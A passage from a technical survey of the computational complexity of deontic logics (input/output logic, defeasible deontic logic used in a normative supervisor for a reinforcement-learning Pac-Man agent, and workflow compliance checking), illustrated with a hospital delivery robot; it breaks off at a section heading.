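- *Basic reusable output*, out₄, does both. It contains what belongs to Cn(*N*(*V*)) for every complete set *V* that includes *A* and *N*(*V*).

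An example from Steen separates the four. In a hospital version, the norms are:

1. (*a*, *x*): if East Ward needs blood, the robot ought to go there.
2. (*b*, *y*): if West Ward needs blood, the robot ought to go there.
3. (*x* ∨ *y*, *z*): if the robot goes to either ward, it ought to disinfect its wheels.

Steen prints the last condition as *x* ∧ *y*, but the outputs listed in the paper are correct only for *x* ∨ *y*.

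| Operator | Both wards need blood (*a*, *b*) | At least one does (*a* ∨ *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ | *x*, *y* | Nothing |
| out₂ | *x*, *y* | *x* ∨ *y* |
| out₃ | *x*, *y*, *z* | Nothing |
| out₄ | *x*, *y*, *z* | *x* ∨ *y*, *z* |

Each entry stands for the listed formulas and their consequences, and "nothing" means only tautologies. The right-hand column might describe a case where the robot learns from a garbled call that a ward needs blood but not which one. Neither *a* nor *b* follows from the input, so a controller that uses out₁ or out₃ derives no obligation to deliver anything.

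Reusing outputs also carries a risk, because the duty to go to a ward then creates a duty to disinfect the wheels whether or not the robot goes. Out₃ and out₄ in effect treat agents as if they do what they ought, so Chisholm's example still produces a contradiction under both.

### The cost of the rule query

In this setting, the rule query is the problem of deciding whether a given formula belongs to the output. Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* (2017), proved that it is coNP-complete for out₁. It is coNP-hard because it includes tautology checking, a coNP-complete problem, as a special case. When the rule set is empty, the output contains exactly the tautologies.

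The query is in coNP because every "no" answer has a short certificate. For each norm that the input does not trigger, the certificate contains a truth assignment that makes the input true and the norm's condition false. A final assignment makes the obligations of all the remaining norms true and the queried formula false. The remaining norms include every triggered one, because no assignment can make the input true and a triggered norm's condition false. The final assignment therefore shows that the queried formula does not follow from the obligations in force.

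Suppose only East Ward needs blood, and we ask whether the robot ought to go to West Ward. An assignment where *a* is true and everything else is false rules out norms 2 and 3. An assignment where *x* is true and *y* is false satisfies the obligation of norm 1 without sending the robot to West Ward. Checking these two assignments only requires evaluating a few formulas.

The hardness proof uses no norms, so the difficulty comes entirely from propositional logic. If the input, the norms and the query contain only simple facts and their negations, joined by "and", a controller can answer the query in polynomial time under out₁ or out₃.

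For out₂ and out₄, Sun and Robaldo use a translation by Makinson and van der Torre that turns each norm into a modal formula, "if *a*, then necessarily *x*". These formulas have no nested operators, so Halpern's result on limited nesting applies, and the query is again coNP-complete.

Out₃ was harder to classify. Sun and Robaldo give an algorithm that repeatedly detaches obligations. They trace it on the norms (*p*, *q*), (*q*, *r*), (*p* ∧ *r*, *s*) and (*t*, *t*), with input *p*, to check whether *t* → *s* is obligatory.

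1. The input *p* triggers (*p*, *q*), so the algorithm adds *q* to its working set.
2. Now *q* triggers (*q*, *r*), and the algorithm adds *r*.
3. Together, *p* and *r* trigger (*p* ∧ *r*, *s*), and the algorithm adds *s*.
4. The condition *t* does not follow from *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, so no further norm applies and the loop stops.
5. The algorithm collects the obligations *q*, *r* and *s*. It leaves out *p*, which is a fact and not an obligation. Since *s* implies *t* → *s*, the answer is "yes".

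A SAT solver tests whether each condition follows from the working set. With *n* norms, this takes at most about *n*² tests. The query is therefore in Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time when each call to a SAT solver counts as one step. Pᴺᴾ contains coNP and may be larger, because later calls can depend on the results of earlier ones. Sun and Robaldo could therefore only place the query between coNP and Pᴺᴾ.

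Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, proved that this problem is coNP-complete. In simplified form, their certificate for a "no" is a set *J* of norms with two properties. The input and the obligations of *J* together trigger no norm outside *J*, and the obligations of *J* do not imply the queried formula. Repeated detachment therefore triggers only norms in *J* and never yields the queried formula. A checker can confirm both properties with one assignment for each norm outside *J* and one for the query, without replaying the rounds of detachment. In the traced example, the first three norms form such a set for the query "is *t* obligatory?". The assignment that makes *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* true and *t* false confirms both properties.

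Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also translate each rule query, for all four operators, into one propositional formula of polynomial size, so a single call to a SAT solver can answer it. When the answer is "no", the solver's assignment describes a countermodel, which can serve as an explanation. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre had written in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (2023) that input/output logic could not explain the absence of an obligation in this way.

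### Violated and conflicting norms

None of the four operators handles violations well. Makinson and van der Torre adapt an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot about a holiday cottage with two norms:

- The cottage should not have a fence or a dog: (⊤, ¬(*f* ∨ *d*)).
- If it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign: (*d*, *f* ∧ *w*).

If the cottage has a dog, even out₁ yields both that there ought to be a fence and that there ought not to be one, and every formula follows from this contradiction.

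The remedy, *constrained output*, keeps as many norms as possible while their output stays consistent with the input. It considers each maximal subset of such norms, meaning one to which no other norm can be added without losing this consistency. The first cottage norm requires that there be no dog, which contradicts the input. The only maximal subset therefore contains just the second norm, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign.

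Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge weaknesses in this method. If the first norm is split into "no fence" and "no dog", there are two maximal subsets, one with the ban on fences and one with the duty to build a fence and a sign. The duty to build a fence is now in dispute, although the code's content has not changed. If the code contains only the unsplit first norm, keeping a dog also cancels the ban on fences. Engineers who encode a hospital's rules could therefore change a robot's duties just by dividing a sentence differently. Splitting every norm as far as possible would fix this case, but Makinson and van der Torre say it looks "suspiciously like hacking".

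When there are several maximal subsets, a designer can choose a *credulous* controller, which accepts an obligation if at least one subset yields it, or a *sceptical* controller, which accepts it only if all of them do. If a ward needs urgent blood during quiet hours, the delivery robot's three obligations have two maximal subsets, one without the duty to enter and one without the duty to stay out. A credulous controller accepts both duties, and a sceptical controller accepts neither. Under reusable output, the sceptical controller does accept "if the robot enters, it reports", because one subset yields "stay out" and the other yields "enter and report", both of which imply it.

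Sceptical answers can be very weak. Sun and Robaldo work through another of Makinson and van der Torre's examples, in which inviting Alice to dinner requires inviting Bob, inviting Bob requires inviting Carol, and inviting Carol requires not inviting Alice. Alice has been invited. Any two of the three norms form a maximal subset under out₃. The credulous answer is to invite Bob and Carol. The sceptical answer is that nobody else need be invited, because one subset omits the norm that inviting Alice requires inviting Bob, and without it nothing triggers the other two.

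### Why conflicts raise the cost

Sun and Robaldo proved that, for all four operators, the credulous query is complete for NPᴺᴾ and the sceptical query is complete for coNPᴺᴾ. NPᴺᴾ, also written Σ₂ᴾ, is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Every "yes" to the credulous query has a short certificate, as does every "no" to the sceptical query, but checking the certificate may require a SAT solver.

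For the credulous query, the certificate is a maximal subset that yields the obligation. The checker uses the solver to confirm that the subset's output is consistent with the facts, that adding any omitted norm would make it inconsistent, and that the obligation follows.

The hardness proof starts from a standard NPᴺᴾ-complete problem about a formula Φ with two groups of variables. The question is whether some choice of values for *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ makes Φ true whatever the values of *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ. Sun and Robaldo translate it into a set of unconditional norms:

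- for each *i*, one norm that requires *p*ᵢ and one that requires ¬*p*ᵢ;
- one norm that requires ¬Φ.

Every maximal subset keeps exactly one norm from each conflicting pair, so it represents one choice of values for the *p*'s. If that choice makes Φ true for all values of the *q*'s, the norms in the subset imply Φ, so the subset cannot contain the norm that requires ¬Φ, and Φ is credulously obligatory. If some values of the *q*'s make Φ false, the subset includes the norm that requires ¬Φ and does not yield Φ. The credulous answer for Φ is therefore "yes" exactly when the answer to the original problem is "yes".

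For the sceptical query, the final norm requires Φ instead of ¬Φ. Every maximal subset then yields Φ exactly when, for every choice of the *p*'s, some values of the *q*'s make Φ true. Deciding whether this condition holds is the standard coNPᴺᴾ-complete problem.

The reduction shows that the extra computation comes from the number of maximal subsets. Twenty independent conflicts produce 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. A hospital can avoid this by ranking all its norms in a strict order and letting each norm outweigh any number of lower ones. The controller then goes down the list once and keeps each norm that is consistent with the facts and the norms already kept. It needs only one consistency test per norm and ends with a single subset.

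Sun and Robaldo admit that their results are "not so comforting" for practical use in areas such as machine ethics, but argue that logics based on possible worlds are worse, citing the undecidability of group STIT. The comparison became less favourable to input/output logic when Rozplokhas later put Åqvist's logics, which also handle violated norms, in coNP, a class contained in both NPᴺᴾ and coNPᴺᴾ. However, Åqvist's logics don't offer a choice between credulous and sceptical answers.

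### Three kinds of permission

To represent permissions, input/output logic adds a second set of pairs, the permissive norms. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish three ways in which an action *x* can be permitted under a condition *a*:

- *Negative permission*: the obligations do not yield ¬*x*. This is weak permission.
- *Positive-static permission*: *x* follows from the obligations together with at most one permissive norm, treated as if it were an obligation. The limit of one matters because permission to enter and permission to stay out do not add up to permission to do both.
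- *Positive-dynamic permission*: adding the prohibition (*a*, ¬*x*) would make the code contradict itself in some possible situation.

Sun and Robaldo illustrate the difference with a code that obliges a man with a salary to pay tax and permits a man over 18 to vote. They ask whether a man is permitted to vote given that he has a salary. The table also covers whether he may drive, which the code does not mention.

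| Kind of permission | May he vote? | May he drive? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes, because nothing forbids it | Yes | NP-complete |
| Positive-static | No, because having a salary does not imply being over 18 | No | coNP-complete |
| Positive-dynamic | Yes, because a ban would conflict with the permission for a salaried man over 18 | No, because a ban would conflict with nothing | NPᴺᴾ-complete |

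Checking negative permission is the rule query with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is NP-complete. Checking positive-static permission takes one rule query for each permissive norm, so it stays in coNP. Sun and Robaldo could not determine the exact class of either problem for out₃, but Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas's theorem implies that the table's results hold for out₃ too.

Positive-dynamic permission is harder to decide because an algorithm has to find a suitable situation and then show that the norms contradict each other in it. The printed proof that this is NPᴺᴾ-hard has a gap, because it uses a norm with Φ as its condition and overlooks situations that make Φ true without settling the *p*'s in the required way. A different reduction repairs it under Sun and Robaldo's definition. This reduction has no obligations, and its permissive norms are (*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) and (¬*p*ᵢ, ¬*p*ᵢ) for each *i*,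 together with (⊤, ¬Φ). The problem is to decide whether something impossible is permitted, so the added prohibition has no effect. The permissions contradict each other in some situation exactly when a choice of the *p*'s makes Φ true for all values of the *q*'s.

This computation need not slow a robot down. Makinson and van der Torre explain that static permission suits a citizen who wants to know whether an action is allowed now, while dynamic permission suits a legislator who is considering a new prohibition. If the hospital wanted to ban the delivery robot from the staff lift during quiet hours, the ban would conflict with the robot's permission to use the lift when it carries blood. Administrators can check for such conflicts before they change the code, and they have hours to do so.

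The three definitions fail when obligations conflict, because they use unconstrained output. If a ward needs urgent blood in quiet hours, the delivery robot's obligations imply everything, so no action is negatively permitted and every action is statically permitted. Dynamic permission fails even in ordinary situations. Because the code already contradicts itself in one possible situation, it still does after any new prohibition, so every action counts as permitted. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre add consistency checks to the definitions of weak and strong permission, but leave dynamic permission for further research.

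### Reasoning with SAT solvers

Most complexity results concern yes-or-no queries. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation also needs a list of its obligations, because an agent that can only check whether a given obligation holds may never check an important one. The full output is infinite, so Steen's method computes a finite list of formulas from which all the others follow.

For out₁, this takes one SAT call per norm. For out₃, repeated detachment takes at most on the order of *n*² calls. For out₂, the method looks for sets of norms where the input guarantees that at least one norm's condition holds, and outputs the disjunction of their obligations. After the garbled call for blood, norms 1 and 2 form such a set and yield *x* ∨ *y*. There can be exponentially many of these sets. Steen's *Goal-Directed Decision Procedures for Input/Output Logics* presents an earlier procedure as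 complete, but that procedure misses *x* ∨ *y* here because it only combines obligations that individual norms state. Out₄ uses the same method as out₂, after adding each norm to the input as an ordinary implication.

For constrained output, the basic procedure in the 2025 paper starts with all the norms and removes them one at a time until the output is consistent. This can be very slow even when few norms conflict. With 30 norms and a single conflicting pair, the procedure tests all 2²⁸ subsets that contain the pair, about 268 million. Steen describes the procedure as mainly illustrative and points to existing techniques that search directly for minimal sets of norms to remove.

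Steen implemented the methods in an open-source program called rio (short for "reasoner for input/output logics"). It can check a proposed obligation or list the obligations in force, and users can rank the norms. Steen's documentation, also titled *rio*, gives an example with three norms, from highest to lowest priority: if the heating is on, the window ought to be closed; the window ought to be open; the heating ought to be on. They conflict under out₃, so rio drops the lowest and returns only the obligation to have the window open. The program accepts only propositional formulas.

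The paper's case study concerns a 2020 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court refused to follow a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond purchases because it considered the judgment methodologically unsound. Steen encoded the dispute with nine norms (two of them identical) and eleven basic propositions, and used out₃ throughout.

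Without constraints, rio returned a contradiction. With constraints, it found three maximal subsets, one matching the European court's position and two matching the German court's. The sceptical output included the German court's obligation to follow the judgment if the judgment was methodologically sound, but did not settle whether it was. The outcome depended on how the user ranked the norms. When Steen ranked the German court's norms about method above the European court's, rio derived that the German court must not follow the judgment. With the opposite ranking, it derived that the court must.

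The study reports no running times and does not test rio on larger rule sets. Steen leaves an extensive evaluation to future work, on the grounds that input/output logic has no other automated systems to compare with and only a few small benchmarks. Rio also does not yet handle permissive norms.

In *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL* (2026), Farjami and Pasetto define constrained output inside Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, so that users can prove general properties of a normative system and have the computer check the proofs. However, higher-order logic is undecidable, unlike the propositional logic that rio uses.

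## Defeasible deontic logic in a supervisor for learning agents

Input/output logic allows any propositional formula in a norm, which makes even its simplest rule query coNP-complete. Defeasible deontic logic allows a much narrower range of formulas, and a program can answer its rule query in time proportional to the size of the rule set, which is fast enough for a controller to consult the norms before every action. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a controller for an agent that plays Pac-Man in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), and tested it at greater length in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

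Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with the game's score as the reward. The resulting policy rates the available actions in every situation. The main norm in the study forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, so the researchers call this version of the agent "vegan".

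The supervisor intervenes before each move:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, which ghosts are scared, and the available actions (at most four directions and stopping).
2. It turns this information into facts and generates rules that connect the norms to the actions. One such rule forbids going north if eating ghosts is forbidden and a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north.
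3. A theorem prover called SPINdle computes which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the policy picks the best of the rest.

Because the ghosts move at random, the connecting rules count any move that could end with Pac-Man eating a ghost as eating one. Because the norms are separate from the policy, engineers can change them without retraining the agent.

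### Rules that can lose

Defeasible logic has three kinds of rule and a ranking.

- A *strict rule* (→) has no exceptions: if a parcel contains urgent blood, it contains blood.
- A *defeasible rule* (⇒) gives a conclusion that normally follows: in quiet hours, the robot must stay out of the ward.
- A *defeater* (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establishes one. "If a doctor has called the robot, it may enter" can cancel the duty to stay out without creating a duty to enter.
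- The *superiority relation* (>) states which of two conflicting rules is stronger. It must not run in a circle.

A conclusion holds defeasibly if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite loses to some stronger applicable rule. If two conflicting rules are unranked, neither conclusion holds. Different supporting rules can defeat different opposing rules. For example, a platypus has fur and is a monotreme, which suggests that it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests that it is not. If the monotreme rule outranks the egg-laying rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, it follows defeasibly that the platypus is a mammal, although neither supporting rule outranks both opposing rules.

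Governatori and colleagues add obligations (⇒O), permissions (⇒P) and a compensation operator (⊗). The rule *a* ⇒O *x* ⊗ *y* makes *x* obligatory if *a* holds, and *y* obligatory if the agent violates *x*.

### One verdict, step by step

Suppose the hospital gives its delivery robot three rules:

- *r*₁: quiet ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ report
- *r*₂: quiet, urgent ⇒O enter
- *r*₃: quiet ⇒O ¬report

The third rule protects staff from messages at night. The ranking is *r*₂ > *r*₁ and *r*₁ > *r*₃. The robot has entered a ward in quiet hours without urgent blood, so the facts are "quiet" and "enter". Must it report?

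1. The condition of *r*₁ holds, so *r*₁ supports a duty to stay out.
2. The only rule for entering is *r*₂, which does not apply because "urgent" is not among the facts. The duty to stay out therefore holds.
3. The robot has entered, so it has violated this duty, and *r*₁ now supports a duty to report.
4. *r*₃ applies too and supports a duty not to report, but it loses to *r*₁.
5. No other rule opposes reporting, so the robot must report.

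If the blood were urgent, *r*₂ would override *r*₁ and the robot would have a duty to enter. There would be no violation to compensate for, so *r*₃ would remain in force and forbid the message.

The ⊗ operator also affects what counts as compliance. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract that requires payment within seven days, or else 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who pays the 10% has complied, though to a lower degree, if these terms are written as one ⊗ rule, but has broken two rules if they are written as three separate ones.

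Two details of the definitions could surprise an engineer. First, an obligation counts as violated unless the facts include its fulfilment, so if the fact "¬enter" is missing, *r*₁ requires the robot to report even if it never entered. Second, an obligation does not imply strong permission, so a controller that required strong permission would keep the robot out even when *r*₂ obliges it to enter.

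### Why the computation is fast

Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001) that a program can compute all the conclusions of a rule set in time proportional to the number of symbols in the set. His algorithm first rewrites the rules to eliminate defeaters and priorities, which lengthens the rule set by at most a constant factor. Then, whenever it proves a literal (a basic proposition or its negation), it deletes that literal from the conditions of all rules. Whenever it shows that a literal is unprovable, it deletes every rule with that literal as a condition. A rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion, and a literal that no remaining rule concludes has no support. Either result may settle another literal and lead to further deletions.

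The algorithm deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once. Linked lists connect each literal to all its occurrences, so each deletion takes constant time and the total time is linear.

This works because conflicts are local, so the algorithm can settle *q* using only the rules for *q* and for ¬*q*, without searching through sets of rules. Default logic, an older formalism for reasoning with exceptions, treats an unresolved conflict between *a* and ¬*a* as two alternative outcomes. Deciding whether a conclusion holds in every outcome is coNP-hard, even for very simple rules.

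The algorithm also saves time by not detecting loops. If the only rule is "*p* → *p*", the logic neither proves *p* nor shows that *p* is unprovable. Maher expects a version that handles loops to take quadratic time. When SPINdle returns an incomplete set of conclusions, the supervisor proceeds as if no action complied.

Governatori and colleagues extended the linear bound to obligations, permissions and compensation, for rule sets without strict rules. They measure size by counting literals and rules but not priorities. The number of priorities can grow with the square of the number of rules, so the bound is linear only if the size includes them.

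Reasoning with variables takes more computation. For a related logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear complexity for propositional rule sets but exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. The Pac-Man supervisor avoids this extra computation by generating only the rules that matter for the current positions, rarely more than 50.

### What the rules cannot express

Conditions and conclusions must be literals, so the robot that hears a garbled call cannot record that East Ward or West Ward needs blood. The logic also does not reason by cases, unlike the operators out₂ and out₄.

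Designers must also write the priorities by hand and specify any conflicts that are not of the form *q* against ¬*q*. A duty to go north and a duty to go south do not conflict in this logic unless designers add rules limiting the agent to one action at a time.

A puzzle by Jörg Hansen shows that local conflict handling can give bad advice. You are going to a party. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend tells you to drive if you go, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink if you go. Your mother outranks your friend, who outranks the acquaintance. Intuitively, you should drive and refuse the drink. If we write the three orders as defeasible rules, going to the party triggers the duties to drive and to drink. Your mother's rule does not apply until you drink. Once you obey the acquaintance, it applies, and you must no longer drive.

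Hansen's imperative logic solves the puzzle by testing the norms together for consistency, in order of rank. A controller with strictly ranked norms can also do this in input/output logic, but Hansen's logic treats each norm as an "if … then" statement. It keeps the mother's and the friend's orders and drops the acquaintance's, so you must drive and have no duty to drink.

If the ranking leaves some norms unordered, the logic accepts an obligation only if every way of completing the ranking yields it. Sun, Zhao and Robaldo (2017) proved in *Norm-based deontic logic for access control, some computational results* that deciding whether an obligation is accepted is coNPᴺᴾ-complete. That is the same class, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as the sceptical query over maximal consistent sets of norms in input/output logic.

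Deontic default logic, which John Horty developed, may be harder still. In this logic, a set of stronger norms can defeat a norm if the agent gives up some weaker ones to make room for the set. Testing for this already requires a search at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Sun and colleagues show that the whole query is in Π₃ᴾ, at the third. They also state a lower bound at the third level, but the printed proof fails because it uses unranked norms that require both *p*ᵢ and ¬*p*ᵢ for every *i*, so the query it constructs always has the answer "no". Their hardness proof for imperative logic does carry over, so the problem is at the second level or above.

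They also give restrictions under which imperative logic takes polynomial time:

- A strict order ranks all the obligations.
- The condition of each norm is a list of basic propositions joined by "and", and its conclusion is a single basic proposition.
- Every fact is a basic proposition or an "if … then" statement with one basic proposition as its conclusion.

As stated, these restrictions rule out conflicts, because making every proposition true satisfies all the facts and norms at once. But the restriction on facts can be loosened to allow facts such as "you cannot both drive and leave the car", and the computation still takes polynomial time. Restricted imperative logic can then solve the party puzzle quickly, if somebody ranks every norm.

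### Ghosts eaten and time spent

Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent on 250 games and tested most of the norm sets on 1,000 games each. The table shows results for the "hungry" policy, which had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 / 870 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 / 20 |
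| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 790 |
| Vegetarian, and avoid danger spots | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0 / 810 |
| Vegan, and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, and avoid whole regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then anything | 91.4% | 1,232 | 48 / 49 |
| Vegan, but after eating a ghost may eat that colour again | 90.6% | 1,216 | 25 / 43 |

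The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly changed the share of games won. In the 2021 tests, the hungry vegan agent had eaten no ghosts in 100 games, so a short run without violations is weak evidence of compliance.

In the last two rows, defeaters lift the prohibition after a violation, so some of the ghosts eaten were permitted. The agent broke its norms 55 and 57 times. The researchers believe rewards for permitted ghosts led the agent into more situations where it could not avoid eating one. That is plausible, but a rise from 43 to 55 or 57 in 1,000 games could also be chance.

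On a laptop, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 97 milliseconds to reach its conclusions in the vegan games. When no action complied, comparing the alternatives took an average of 46 milliseconds and at most 114. The researchers call the overhead "not prohibitive" but substantial, and expect it to cause problems in applications that must process large amounts of data quickly.

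### When every action breaks a norm

The supervisor guarantees that the agent takes a compliant action if one is available, as judged by the supervisor's facts and rules. Neufeld and colleagues argue that vegan Pac-Man has no compliant action in only two situations, in a passage with a scared ghost on each side or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. Two ghosts cannot block three or more ways out. Standing still does not help, because a ghost may walk into Pac-Man.

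In these cases, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each available action, it assumes that the action is obligatory, runs the prover, and subtracts the number of defeated rules from the number of applied ones. The policy then chooses among the highest-scoring actions. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

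This takes at most five runs of the prover, but the score gives every rule the same weight. A hospital robot would treat a breach of courtesy as seriously as a patient's death, and an engineer could double the weight of a norm by writing it as two rules. Contrary-to-duty obligations can correct the choice in particular cases. The researchers added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. They then replayed a recorded situation with one scared ghost directly east and another around the corner to the northwest. Every option still violated the vegan norm, but the supervisor now recommended only stopping.

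The supervisor can also miss a violation because the facts change after it checks a move. In one test, Pac-Man and the blue ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked Pac-Man's move, so no rule forbade the move. The game then made the ghost scared before resolving the collision, and Pac-Man ate the ghost.

The supervisor also checks only the next move. It treats entering a dead end as compliant, even if a ghost will then block the exit and force a violation. The delivery robot could face a similar problem if it set out with urgent blood at 21:55 for a ward ten minutes away, where quiet hours begin at 22:00. Every step complies until the robot reaches the door, where one norm requires it to enter and another forbids it. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo proved in 2008 that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing such a situation.

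To fix this, the researchers marked dangerous places by hand and forbade the agent to enter them. This worked for the vegetarian agent, but forbidding power pellets reduced vegan Pac-Man's win rate to 13.9%. The ban created new places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The agent had also learned its policy without the ban, so it kept choosing the blocked move, and its second choice was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man could then stand beside a power pellet until a ghost caught it. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the agent needs some way to plan ahead. It could search over whole plans, but finding a compliant plan is PSPACE-complete in general.

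### Norms in training

An agent can also learn to respect norms during training. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards and penalties into account, so an agent penalized for each violation can learn to avoid dead ends. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a vegan Pac-Man that ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, close to the supervised hungry agent's 0.043. But compliance then depends on how well the agent has learned, engineers must retrain it whenever a norm changes, and the policy does not show which norm ruled out an action.

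Several later projects combine training with explicit norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor's verdicts in both training and play. Its norm is a general duty of benevolence, and under further rules, eating a ghost violates that duty. The learning method was too simple for the full game, so the experiment used a miniature maze with one ghost. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024), Neufeld added violation counting, a technique that lets agents learn from a wider range of norm sets.

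Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) do without the theorem prover in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. A restraining bolt, a device from safe reinforcement learning, gives an agent extra rewards for meeting specifications written in temporal logic. Their version instead minimises penalties for violations, and their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and temporal obligations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes a "normative end-to-end pipeline" for learning agents.

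Other researchers kept the filter and replaced the logic. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming, where a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. Weak constraints are rules that the solver may break for a penalty, which suits norms that an agent can violate. Queries become harder again, because checking that a conclusion holds in every such set is coNP-hard.

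## Checking a fixed procedure against obligations with deadlines

The Pac-Man supervisor checks one move at a time, so it can let an agent reach a position where every action breaks a norm. A hospital could write out a delivery robot's whole procedure as a workflow, with branches and parallel steps, and check all of it before the robot sets off. Most of the theory for such checks comes from business process compliance, a field that studies whether a company's procedures, such as those for approving loans or building cars, obey the law. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that the field's models can also represent an agent's plans. These checks require a procedure fixed in advance, so systems that construct their own plans under timed rules pose a different problem.

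### Workflows and their executions

In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen (2015) build workflows from single tasks and three kinds of block:

- A *sequence* runs its parts in order.
- A *choice* (XOR) runs exactly one of its parts.
- A *parallel block* (AND) runs all its parts in any order, and steps of one part may fall between steps of another.

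A block can contain other blocks but cannot partly overlap them, and there are no loops, so the robot performs each task at most once. The nesting condition is realistic for businesses, since 406 of 604 reference workflows from the software company SAP satisfy it.

Each task has a list of literals that become true when the robot performs it, and all other facts stay the same. An *execution* is one complete run through the workflow.

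Suppose the robot has to load blood and announce its visit, in either order, and then enter the ward. It can announce the visit by messaging the nurse or by ringing the ward's bell. This workflow has four executions:

1. load, message, enter
2. message, load, enter
3. load, ring, enter
4. ring, load, enter

### Obligations that start and end

A conditional obligation has a trigger, a deadline and a condition to fulfil. The deadline is an event, such as the robot's entry into the ward, rather than a clock time. The end of the workflow counts as a deadline for every obligation still active.

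An *achievement obligation* requires the condition to hold at least once before the deadline. For example, once the robot has loaded blood, the nurse must know about the delivery by the time the robot enters. A *maintenance obligation* requires the condition to hold the whole time until the deadline. For example, the cool box must stay shut from loading until delivery. A *punctual obligation* requires the condition to hold in the very next state.

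Opposite duties always conflict in standard deontic logic, but deadlines can make them compatible. Colombo Tosatto (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, gives the example of researchers who must submit a paper by Sunday and must also meet friends at the pub on Saturday or Sunday. They cannot finish the paper at the pub, but they can go there on Saturday and submit on Sunday. A duty to do something at least once by a deadline (an achievement obligation) conflicts with a duty to avoid doing it throughout a period (a maintenance obligation) only if the first duty's whole active period falls within the second's. The delivery robot's duties to enter the ward and to stay out during quiet hours conflict if the blood is due before quiet hours end, but if it is due later, the robot can wait.

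A *compensation* is an obligation that takes effect when the agent violates an earlier one, as with the ⊗ operator in defeasible deontic logic. An execution violates a chain of compensations only if it violates every obligation in the chain.

In *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen let a compensation start in the same state as the violation, so they can represent the rule "don't kill, but if you kill, do it gently", where the act that breaks the prohibition must also satisfy the compensation. They also distinguish workflows that always fulfil the original obligation from workflows that sometimes only compensate for breaking it. A robot that enters the ward every night and reports each entry complies only in the second, weaker sense.

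### Partial and full compliance

A workflow is *partially compliant* if at least one execution fulfils all the obligations, and *fully compliant* if every execution does. The example workflow is partially compliant with the duty to inform the nurse, because the two executions that include a message fulfil it. It is not fully compliant, because the robot may ring the bell instead.

A safety guarantee needs full compliance, because partial compliance shows only that the robot could follow the procedure without breaking a rule. Partial compliance is still useful to a designer, who can delete the bell from the workflow and keep the message. But if the robot rings the bell only when the network is down, deleting that branch leaves it with no way to announce the visit then. Neither definition distinguishes the robot's own choices from those that circumstances force on it, but full compliance is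 safe in both cases because it covers every branch.

### Where the cost enters

Before checking obligations, an engineer would want to know that the workflow is structurally correct, meaning that no execution gets stuck, either because no task is available or because the robot stays busy without reaching the end. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues report that an algorithm can check this in linear time for properly nested workflows. Intuitively, each block can be checked separately, since blocks that always finish combine into a workflow that always finishes.

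Checking a single execution against the obligations is also fast. The algorithm in the 2015 paper by Colombo Tosatto and colleagues goes through the states in order and keeps a list of active obligations. It removes those that the robot has fulfilled or that have expired without a violation, and stops at the first violation. Its running time is at most proportional to the product of the number of tasks, the number of obligations and the time needed to evaluate one formula. Compensation multiplies this bound by the length of the longest chain.

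The difficulty comes from combining the two problems. A task's compliance can depend on what the robot did in a distant block, so a checker cannot in general evaluate each block separately. Trying every execution is also impractical, because 20 parallel tasks can run in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

### Partial compliance and Hamiltonian paths

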